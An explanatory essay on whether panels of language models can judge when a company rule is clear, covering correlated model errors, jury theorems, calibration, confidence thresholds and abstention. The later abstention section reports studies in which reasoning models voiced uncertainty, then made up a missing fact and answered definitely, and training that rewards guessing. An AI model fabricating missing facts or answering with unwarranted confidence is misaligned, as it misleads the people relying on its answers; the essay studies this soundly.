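All of these studies compare models with other models or with people answering a survey. Prediction markets can be used to test models against real disputes. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet on future events, and each contract has written rules for deciding who won. On Polymarket, a user can challenge a proposed result, and holders of the UMA digital token then vote on it. In 2025, traders disputed whether the dark jacket, shirt and trousers Ukraine's president wore to a NATO summit counted as a "suit". The contract drew more than $200 million in trading.

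*Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), a Free Systems newsletter article, describes how Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal tried to predict such disputes from the wording of 10,000 contracts. They had a single model, GPT-4.1, grade each contract from 0 to 3 on ten possible flaws, such as failing to name a source that would settle the question. They then trained a statistical model on the grades and the record of actual disputes. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the statistical model picked the disputed one about three times in four (an AUC of roughly 0.75). The strongest warning signs were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which person or thing counted, and no named source.

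Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, got a much less encouraging result. They showed four models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed Polymarket contracts and asked which would end in a dispute. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o only 40%, when guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that most disputes arise from outside events, such as conflicting news reports, rather than unclear wording.

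The studies differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. The statistical model in Free Systems learned from thousands of outcomes which flaws mattered, while Wen and colleagues gave their models only 12 examples. Hall and Paschal also excluded challenges that failed because they came too early, which have little to do with wording. But their result may look better than it is. GPT-4.1 might have memorized some of the disputes from its training data. It may also be hard to write clear contracts about events that are hard to judge, in which case better wording would not prevent disputes. Hall and Paschal raise both possibilities and plan to test the method on contracts that are still undecided.

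In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues took 259 contracts whose outcome users had challenged. They let models search the web for information available before the final vote and asked each model three times who should win. Qwen Max matched the final vote on 231 contracts. It gave the same answer all three times on 249, so asking it repeatedly revealed almost none of the disputes.

Ten specific questions about a text seem to work better than one general question about its ambiguity, at least once a company has records of past disputes to learn from. Specific questions can also reveal a problem that no panel of interpreters would notice. Free Systems describes an English case from the 1860s in which a merchant sold cotton due to arrive on the *Peerless* from Bombay. Two ships of that name were sailing the route, and the buyer and seller meant different ones. Interpreters who had only the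 contract would have agreed that it meant the *Peerless*, but a checklist would have included the question of whether the name identified a single ship.

Someone using a checklist to review the gift policy would ask who counts as a supplier. That question would expose the gap in Case C even if every member of a panel read the policy the same way. The checklist would also flag the missing definition in Case A, where it makes no difference because the giver is obviously a supplier. The checklist is therefore better suited to drafting the policy than to deciding which requests to refer.

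## How much a unanimous panel proves

A unanimous reading is good evidence that a rule is clear if the panel's members make their mistakes independently, because nine interpreters would hardly all make the same mistake by coincidence. But models that learned from similar text might misread a rule in similar ways, in which case their agreement proves much less than the number of votes suggests.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

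The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematics behind this intuition, his jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose that each juror has the same chance, above one half, of reaching the right verdict, and that jurors' errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a jury of three and 90% on a jury of nine.

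A unanimous vote is far stronger evidence under the same assumptions. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, nine matching votes put the odds that the answer is right at (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1.

Panel members are independent if learning that one erred in a case doesn't make it more likely that another did too. Members who never confer may still not be independent. For example, nine matching votes from copies of one model, all answering at temperature zero, provide no more evidence than one vote, which gives odds of 2.3 to 1.

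### The effective number of votes

Most panels fall somewhere between nine independent interpreters and nine copies. A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, expresses where. Score each interpreter's answer in a case as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *v* be the variance of that score and *r* the average correlation between two interpreters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The share of *k* interpreters who are wrong is the average of *k* such scores. Its variance is the sum of *k* variances of *v* and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rv*, divided by *k*²:

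variance of the average = v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

For *n* independent interpreters the variance would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.128, or 2.18 votes. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, which is just under 2.6 here, so adding any number of models with the same correlation would add less than half a vote.

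| Average correlation of errors | 9 members | 32 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

### Nine models and 100 human labels

Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. For each of 1,000 pairs of a passage and a statement, the models had to say whether the statement followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither. This task is fairly close to asking whether a rule settles a case. Kohli took the pairs from a collection in which 100 people had labeled each one, drawing equally from those with low, moderate and high disagreement.

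All nine models agreed on 319 items, and their answer matched the human majority on 90.9% of them. The models were wrong on the other 29, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items, or none of the 319. When at least one model dissented, the panel's majority was right 63.1% of the time.

Overall, the panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent voters. More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Weighting each model by its accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers, raised the panel's accuracy to 72.2%, while a method that infers each model's error pattern from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one.

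Using models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a company than between companies, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering slightly reduced the panel's effective votes, to 1.94.

People did better, with ten of them worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. But Kohli estimated this by drawing ten of each item's 100 labels at random and scoring them against the majority label from the same 100 people. A misreading that most people shared would count as correct, so the comparison makes the human annotators look better than they are.

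### When the majority is not the right answer

In all these figures, "wrong" means different from the human majority. On some items the two most popular labels tied, for example at 49 votes each, but the data set still recorded one of them as right. An interpreter who chose the other had not made a mistake in any ordinary sense. The figures therefore measure how well a panel predicts the more popular reading, not how well it notices that a text is unclear.

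All nine models missed the majority label on 51 items. Of these, 36 were in the third of the sample that people disagreed on most, and only five were in the third they disagreed on least. On average, 35% of people had chosen the answer the panel preferred. So in most of these cases, people really disagreed and the models all sided with the minority. Some of the unanimous answers that count as right may be just as disputed, because an answer counts as right even if 49% of people rejected it.

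A fairer test of a clarity score is whether the panel disagrees in the same cases as people do. Kohli found a correlation of 0.30 between the entropy of the models' answers and the entropy of people's, so disagreement within a panel is only weak evidence that people would disagree.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a larger panel of 32 models and found that, by Kohli's measure, it was still worth only about two votes. They also compared how the panel split on each item with how the 100 people split. On three datasets, the panel matched the people's split about as closely as a random sample of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people would have. A different panel of 32 models, which judged whether online comments were toxic, did no better than a sample of 1.5 people. On this evidence, a company that wants to know whether its employees would disagree about the two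 concert tickets in Case B could learn as much from asking four of them as from asking such a panel.

### Other tasks and newer models

Correlated errors also occur outside Kohli's panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Some of that agreement must come from the questions, since certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But errors were more alike in models from the same company, and also in more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Replacing a panel's members with better models may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect.

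Models also give similar answers when no answer is right or wrong. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, with time as a river or as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this, having found one dominant metaphor, the river, and many rare ones. They also object that Jiang and colleagues never measured how similar people's answers would be, and that answers to the same request score as similar even when they express different ideas. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this.

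Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of many answers, and found that models' ratings matched people's less well when the people disagreed among themselves. This finding doesn't depend on the clusters, and it matters more for clarity scores than the previous one because a clarity score has to detect the cases where people disagree.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all fail on the same problem. Of 330 competition mathematics problems, all the models got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but Chen also proves that no average of pairwise correlations can determine that rate.

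Suppose three interpreters are each wrong in half of all cases, and no two of them have correlated errors. If all three are independent, they are all wrong in one case in eight. Now suppose instead that cases come in four equally common kinds. All three interpreters get the first kind wrong, and a different one of them gets each of the other kinds wrong. Each interpreter is still wrong half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong in one case in four. The effective number of votes is three in both scenarios, so it can't show how far to trust a unanimous answer.

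Shared errors are also more dangerous when the panel answers a yes/no question about a rule, because members who are all wrong will all give the same answer. Models that all fail a mathematics problem may give different wrong answers, and their disagreement is a warning.

The results in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) are much more favorable. Eleven models judged whether an answer meant the same as a reference answer. On 400 conversations that people also judged, the panel's verdict matched theirs 99.1% of the time when it was unanimous and 94.8% when it was split. The two human annotators had agreed on 97.5% of the conversations, so few of these cases were doubtful. Unanimity seems to be good evidence on questions like Case A, the $900 watch, where people would agree too, but Kohli's items included many more like Case B.

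A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, built from several model families and prompts, that was worth about 2.6 votes and still outperformed each of its members. Correlations also vary widely by task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, although Kohli had found models from these two families to be the most alike. A company can't assume that a correlation someone else measured will hold for its gift policy.

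### When every interpreter sees the same text

Nine models that receive the gift rule but not the policy owner's earlier decisions could all make the mistake in Case C without reasoning badly, by taking "supplier" in its everyday sense and allowing the bidder's dinner.

Dietrich and List (2004) explain in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* why more votes don't help here. Condorcet's theorem requires the truth itself to be the last common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the last common cause is usually the evidence that every juror sees, so misleading evidence misleads them all.

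Suppose the wording of a company's rules leads careful readers to the wrong answer in 5% of cases. A panel that always finds what the wording suggests will be right 95% of the time, whether it has nine members or 9,000.

*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) isolates the problem in an experiment where models had to determine the state of a record, such as a warehouse dispatch, from three earlier reports that might be wrong. The researchers set the true value at random and withheld the source record, so the models could not recover the value by reasoning. They could only pass on what the reports contained. New information about the true value came only from a separate step that read the source record. In Case C, the policy owner's decisions serve as the source record.

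Unanimity can become weaker evidence as a panel grows. *Too good to be true* (2016) shows this for witnesses at police line-ups. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased toward the suspect, the case against him is strongest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are less convincing than three. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so ten of them would rarely all agree, and a biased line-up becomes the more likely explanation.

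The same calculation works for a panel of interpreters. Suppose that in 1% of cases some unnoticed company usage leads every member to the wrong answer, and that in the rest each member is independently right 70% of the time.

| Members, all in agreement | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 9 | 80% |
| 20 | 7% |

The decline depends on members who would normally disagree. If models give matching answers in most easy cases, another agreement is not suspicious in itself. But the example shows that a rare shared failure can account for much of the error that remains when the panel is unanimous, even if it barely affects the panel's average accuracy.

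### Making the votes less redundant

Choosing models from different developers is the obvious remedy, and its effect is small. If two models each have an error rate of *p*, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two models each err 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong in 9.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found this pattern in 15 openly available models. They read the models' verdicts on true and false claims from internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by the same amount as in the example, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another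 way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

A developer who picks the most accurate models may also be picking the most redundant ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven best models and replaced at most two members. They always found a swap that made the panel more varied and slightly more accurate, and the models they removed were among the six best.

The company should test any panel against the policy owner's past rulings, without showing the panel those rulings. Kohli's estimate of the effective number became stable at around 200 items, which is more rulings than most companies will have about gifts. A company with fewer would do better to count how often a unanimous reading contradicts a ruling. If 30 unanimous readings all match the rulings, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, by the same calculation used for repeated answers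 from one model.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no rulings. The system prompts each model separately on whether the rule allows the dinner and whether it forbids it. If two models output yes to both questions, they share an error, whatever the policy owner thinks. The check would not catch Case C, where every model's answers are consistent: the rule allows the dinner and does not forbid it.

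Another approach is to change how the interpreters work. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if the models had used one formal language and 22% if they had used two. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 10% to 6%. Using two languages helped, but all the models still worked from the same description of each task.

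Giving interpreters different *information* addresses the cause of the error in Case C. One could receive the policy owner's past decisions, another the drafts of the policy, and a third the questions employees have asked about it. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, a simulation in the Computational Model Library, supports this. Representing groups equally can improve verdicts when they hold different information, and if one group has especially strong evidence, the jury may need that group to reach the right verdict.

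An interpreter given only a third of the file will often be less competent than one given all of it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in tension. The system also shouldn't settle the matter by a vote. In Case C, the interpreter with the past decisions would lose eight to one, although it is the only one that has the right answer.

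A person can add a view that another model would not. Suppose a company adds one employee to Kohli's nine models, and the employee is as accurate as the models but makes unrelated errors. With equal votes, the panel's effective size rises from 2.18 to 2.62, whereas a tenth model would raise it only to 2.21. Giving the employee about a third of the total weight raises it to 3.18. The benefit depends on whom the company asks, because a new employee would probably read "supplier" just as the models do, while a buyer who has dealt with bidders for years may know how the policy owner treats them.

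### What a dissenting vote is worth

A reasoned dissent is stronger evidence against clarity than unanimity is for it. Under acte clair, a reading must be equally obvious to other competent interpreters, so one competent panel member who rejects it for a good reason is enough to cast doubt on its obviousness, however closely the other members' errors are correlated. Unanimity supports a claim of clarity only to the extent that the members might have disagreed if the rule were unclear, and models that share training data and see the same text might have agreed anyway.

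A dissent is only weak evidence that the panel is wrong, and it is useful mainly for its reasons. In Kohli's data, unanimity multiplied the odds that the panel was right by about 3.9, while dissent multiplied the odds that it was wrong by only 1.5. At least one model dissented on 681 of the 1,000 items, and something that common can't be very informative each time it happens.

When people dissent, their reasons often include facts that the others lack. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) models a jury in which each member starts with some private evidence and may disclose it. In a large jury, the members of the minority together very likely have all the evidence for their side. This result doesn't apply to models that receive identical files, because none of them has private evidence. A dissenting model's answer may still reflect something that the other answers leave out, such as the purpose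 of the rule.

Much dissent is random error. If each of nine models errs at random in 5% of cases, at least one will dissent in 37% of cases where the rule is perfectly clear. Such errors are common. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. One of the strongest models they tested this way still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

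A system can therefore question the dissenter again in new conversations, with the options in a different order. If the dissent disappears, it was probably a slip. If it persists, the system should check how often that model dissents in general, since a model that answers "forbidden" to everything will also keep dissenting. It should then check the stated reason against the facts. If the model dissented because it read the $900 watch as costing $90, its dissent doesn't show that the rule is unclear.

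When a panel is unanimous, no member has raised an objection, so the system has to supply one. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, proposes two tests. One compares the members' explanations to see whether they support each other. The other shows the members evidence against their shared answer and counts how many keep it. For the bidder's dinner, the system could tell each model that the policy owner may use "supplier" more broadly than in ordinary English. If several models then change their answer or respond that they would need to see her earlier decisions, the system should look those decisions up or refer the question.

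## Answering only above a confidence threshold

A system can use the share of matching answers, the entropy of a panel or a model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer a question. In *selective prediction*, the system answers when its clarity score reaches a threshold and refers the question when it doesn't. The threshold determines how many employees get an immediate answer and how many of those answers are wrong. To choose it, a company has to know how often answers with a given score, such as 0.9, are correct.

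### Calibration and ranking

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that nine in ten answers scored 0.9 are correct. Researchers measure how far scores are from this with the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into bands by score, find the gap in each band between the average score and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Suppose a system scores 100 answers at 0.9 and gets 80 right, and scores another 100 at 0.6 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.075.

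A confidence threshold is useful only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A system that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure of how well a score ranks answers is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

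Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, corrected GPT-4o's token probabilities afterwards by applying a temperature of 4.1, the value that gave the lowest calibration error on 1,000 questions with known answers. With two possible answers, that temperature lowers a raw probability of 99% to 75%, which gives some idea of how overconfident the raw probabilities were. The correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't help a model that is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

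### Right according to whom

These definitions depend on knowing which answers are right. For a question about the gift rule, "right" could mean that the reading matches the policy owner's ruling, that most employees share it, or that nearly all of them do. A company can calibrate the same score to any of these targets, but the targets lead to different thresholds.

Suppose the company has 400 old questions about gifts, along with the policy owner's ruling on each, and has asked 20 employees to interpret the rule for each case. The table shows how often the system's interpretation met each target.

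| Clarity score | Questions | Most employees agreed | Policy owner agreed | At least 19 of 20 employees agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 75 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 100 | 94 | 85 | 40 |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 72 | 15 |

If the company wants at least 95% of the system's answers to match the majority reading, it can set the threshold at 0.80, because 292 of the 300 answers above that score match. If the answers must match the policy owner's rulings, the threshold rises to 0.90, and the system answers half the questions instead of three-quarters. Near-unanimity requires a threshold of 0.99, at which the system answers only a quarter of the questions.

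Near-unanimity is the strictest target in this example, but meeting it does not guarantee a match with the policy owner's rulings. In Case C, nearly every employee who sees only the text might say that the rule allows the bidder's dinner. A system that agrees with them meets both agreement targets but contradicts the policy owner. In Case B, suppose she has ruled that the two concert tickets count as one gift. A system that answers "forbidden" matches her ruling, but employees are evenly split and the answer is little better than a lucky guess. Calibrating only to rulings would count that guess as a success.

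The closest equivalent to acte clair is to count a reading as right only if nearly all competent interpreters share it and the policy owner also agrees. In this example, labeling readings this way would take 8,000 employee readings as well as the 400 rulings, so most companies would have to settle for the rulings and a smaller survey.

### Judges with different thresholds

The 95% threshold in this example was arbitrary, and judges face the same difficulty in deciding when a text is clear enough, though they don't use a numerical threshold. Brett Kavanaugh, then a federal appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, raised this problem in *Fixing Statutory Interpretation*, a 2016 book review. Several principles of American statutory interpretation, including the use of legislative history, depend on whether a judge first finds the text clear or ambiguous. Kavanaugh argued that judges often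 can't make that decision "in a settled, principled, or evenhanded way" (abstract quoted in Blackman, 2016, *Kavanaugh*).

Two judges can agree on how likely a reading of a statute is to be correct and still disagree about whether the statute is clear. Suppose both think there is an 80% chance that the government's reading is correct. If one calls a text clear at 70% and the other only at 90%, the first will stop at the text, while the second will go on to the legislative history and may decide the case differently. Neither has misread the statute, and nothing in it establishes which threshold is right.

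In a later lecture, *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, Kavanaugh (2018) said that no definitive guide exists and that too much depends on judges' "personally instinctive assessments". *How Clear is “Clear”?* quotes a 1988 article in which Judge Easterbrook wrote, "There is no metric for clarity."

Kavanaugh's remedy is for courts to rely less on the distinction. A company can't follow that advice, because its system must either answer or refer every question, but it can write down its threshold and apply the same one to every employee. It might still want more than one threshold for different kinds of questions. *Clarity Doctrines* points out that clarity matters in many parts of American law. An unclear criminal statute may lead a court to side with the defendant, while a clear constitutional rule can make an official liable for damages. The consequences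 of a mistake differ so much between these cases that there is little reason to expect one degree of clarity to suit both. For the same reason, a company might accept a lower confidence score for a question about a $110 fruit basket than for one about a bidder's dinner.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed in papers published in 1957 and 1970 how the threshold should depend on the consequences. Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right. Answering then costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error on average, while referring has a fixed cost. The system should therefore answer only if

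p ≥ 1 − (cost of referring ÷ cost of an error)

If a wrong answer costs the company 20 times as much as a question to the head of compliance, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.95. If a wrong answer costs only twice as much, the threshold is 0.5, and with two possible readings the system should always answer. Setting the threshold this way assumes that the head of compliance is always right and that the company can put a price on errors, and both conditions are hard to meet.

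A company that can't specify the costs can still examine the trade-off between error and coverage, the share of questions the system answers. In the table, where errors are measured against the policy owner's rulings, a threshold of 0.99 gives an error rate of 2% and coverage of 25%. At 0.90 the figures are 4% and 50%, and at 0.80 they are 7.7% and 75%. If the system answers everything, it is wrong in 12.75% of cases. Chow proved that no other way of choosing which questions to answer gives fewer errors at the same coverage, provided *p* is the true probability. If the score were badly calibrated, the company would misjudge its position on this trade-off, and if it ranked questions badly, the system would make more errors at the same coverage.

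### Setting the threshold on labeled cases

Choosing the lowest threshold that kept errors under the limit on past cases is too optimistic, and the thresholds from the table above were chosen this way. At a threshold of 0.90, the system contradicted the policy owner in eight of 200 cases, or 4%. But if its true error rate were 5%, a sample of 200 cases would still contain eight or fewer errors about a third of the time.

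Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, devised a procedure that allows for this kind of luck. They wanted to use language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. The user picks a limit α on the error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and counts the labeled cases that score above it (*n*) and the errors among them (*e*). It then calculates

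upper limit = the largest error rate R at which the chance of *e* or fewer errors in *n* cases is at least δ

If the upper limit is no higher than α, the procedure lowers the threshold and tests again. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model will then agree with people on at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases it answers.

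With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold with 100 labeled cases above it passes with five errors and fails with six, whereas the obvious method would accept ten. If there are no errors, 22 cases are enough. A company that wants 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5% needs 59 cases without an error, by the same formula applied earlier to ten identical answers.

The order of the tests matters. A company that tried 50 thresholds and kept the best would have 50 chances to be misled by a lucky sample. This procedure stops at the first failure, so it can reach an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. However, very few cases may score above the strictest threshold. With only ten, even a perfect record gives an upper limit of 21% on the error rate, and the procedure would stop at the first test. The list should therefore start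 at a threshold with enough cases above it to pass.

With a 5% limit and δ at 10%, the procedure rejects every threshold in the gift table. Even at 0.99, where the system made two errors in 100 cases, the evidence is slightly too weak, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would do that well about 12% of the time, which is more than the 10% allowed. Four hundred rulings are more than most companies have, but they are too few to certify a 5% error rate in this example. The company could collect more rulings or accept a limit of 10%, which the 0.90 threshold meets easily.

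### Simulated annotators

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but an unreliable score forces the system to refer most cases. Jung and colleagues found that the usual scores were unreliable when GPT-4 Turbo judged pairs of chatbot answers. The model's token probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.217, and its stated confidence had an error of 0.215. Both overestimated how often people would agree with its judgments.

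The *Simulated Annotators* method measures confidence by prompting the model several times, typically five. Each prompt includes a few examples of how one human annotator judged earlier pairs. The score is the average probability of the most favored answer across the prompts, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree. For the gift rule, each prompt could contain a different employee's answers to old questions. The score estimates expected agreement, which is closer to what acte clair requires than the model's own certainty.

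Simulating different people's preferences lowered the calibration error to 0.095 and raised the AUROC to 0.723, from 0.642 for token probabilities. Most of the improvement in calibration came from showing the model five different sets of examples, which reduced its overconfidence. With the same examples but randomly assigned labels, the error still fell to 0.113, so the real people's preferences added only a little.

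The full system used three models. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judged each pair first. If its confidence score was below its threshold, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and if that score was also too low, to GPT-4 Turbo. If no model was confident enough, the system gave no answer. The researchers tested the system on summaries of online posts and aimed for 90% agreement, using 500 labeled cases to set the thresholds. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

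| Method | Share of cases answered | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, lowest threshold with observed error under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The models are several generations old, so the coverage figures are out of date, but the comparison between the last two rows should still hold. Thresholds chosen by their observed error missed the target in more than half the runs. The tested thresholds met it at about the rate guaranteed in theory, and the share of cases answered was only two percentage points lower.

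In a separate test on chatbot conversations, Jung and colleagues checked whether the system withheld answers in the cases that divide people. They collected three to five human judgments on each pair. On average, 81.5% of people sided with the majority where the system gave no answer, and 90.2% did where it answered. The system therefore detected some real disagreement, but about one person in ten still disagreed with the majority in the cases it answered. Calibrating to a majority label allows this much disagreement, so an answer from the system does not show that a reading is equally obvious to everyone.

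### Conformal methods

With *conformal* methods, the system produces a set of readings instead of one reading and a score. The company chooses how often the set must contain the right reading, such as at least 95% of the time, and uses the labeled cases to determine how inclusive the sets must be to achieve that. If the question is whether the rule forbids a gift, the set may contain "forbidden", "allowed" or both, and the system refers the question if it contains both. In a version that Kumaran and colleagues summarize, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues use the consistency of a language model's repeated answers to decide when it should abstain.

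The 95% figure can mislead a company that wants to know how many wrong answers its employees will receive. A set containing both readings can't be wrong, so all the misses occur among the questions the system answers. If the system refers half of all questions, an overall miss rate of 5% means that one in ten of its answers is wrong. Jung and colleagues note that such methods usually control the risk on average across all the labeled samples a user might have drawn. Their own procedure instead limits the chance that the sample the user drew is misleading.

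### Averages, and rules that change

Both kinds of guarantee are averages, and an average can hide a group of cases in which the system is always wrong. Suppose a system answers 200 questions, 190 about ordinary suppliers and ten about bidders. If it answers every supplier question correctly but wrongly allows every bidder's dinner, its error rate is 5%. An employee with a question about a bidder would learn nothing useful from the system's 95% accuracy. Acte clair concerns the provision and the case before the court, so a court could hardly decline to refer a question on the ground that the court is usually right.

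A company can set separate thresholds for types of question it knows to be risky, but it then needs enough labeled cases of each type. Showing that the error rate on questions about bidders is below 5% would take at least 59 rulings on bidders. Somebody would also have to notice that bidders are a separate type, and a company that had noticed this would do better to amend the rule.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labeled ones, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots' answers. The target still held in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. But people's standards for a good answer stayed the same in that test, so it doesn't show what happens when a company changes its rules. If the head of compliance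 raises the gift limit from $100 to $150, some of the old rulings become wrong, and the threshold based on them loses its guarantee.

Employees may also change how they ask. Once they learn that the system approves two $60 tickets if they ask about each one separately, more of them will ask that way, and a rare kind of question will become common. The labeled cases won't reveal this if new rulings come only from the low-scoring questions that the system refers to the policy owner. The company would also need to send the owner a random sample of the questions the system answered.

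### Training a model to abstain

Instead of applying a separate threshold, developers can train the model to decline. Kumaran and colleagues describe one method, by Tjandra and colleagues, that uses semantic entropy during training to identify the questions a model should decline. Another, Self-REF, trains the model to output a special marker for its confidence. If a model always interprets an ambiguous rule the same way, its semantic entropy is zero, so the first method would encourage it to keep answering.

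Reinforcement learning sets a threshold whether or not the developer intends it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *w* points and "I don't know" earns nothing. Answering earns *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if

p > w/(1 + w)

Training that rewards right answers but scores wrong answers the same as abstentions teaches a model to guess, because guessing every time gets the best score. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence. A 95% threshold requires a 19-point penalty.

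Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report results in *AbstentionBench* that fit this explanation. They gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog of unstated weight at 5 mg per kilogram. Other questions rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion or had no known answer. An answer counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones.

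*AbstentionBench* also compared two models trained for reasoning to their counterparts without that training. The training improved accuracy but cut abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Sometimes a model expressed uncertainty while reasoning, then made up the missing fact and gave a definite answer. The paper also followed one family of models through successive stages of training. In most categories, abstention improved as the models learned from examples and human preferences, then got worse in the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

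*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. This is mildly encouraging because training a model to use information it has is easier than giving it information it lacks. A prompt describing when to abstain already helped in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests.

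*AbstentionBench* tested models from the period of GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. Its questions about missing context resemble the message from the employee who writes only that a supplier has offered "a watch". None of its six categories consists of questions like Case B, where the facts are complete and the rule has two defensible readings.

### Telling a model which threshold to use

A company might try to save effort by writing the threshold into the prompt, telling the model to answer only if it is at least 95% sure. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models follow such an instruction. They measured each model's confidence on factual questions with four options before telling it that it could decline to answer.

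Internal confidence drives a model's decision to answer or abstain. The researchers altered the activations associated with confidence in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they suppressed confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% of the time when they boosted it. Without being given a threshold, GPT-4o behaved as if it had one of about 77%, although it shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose.

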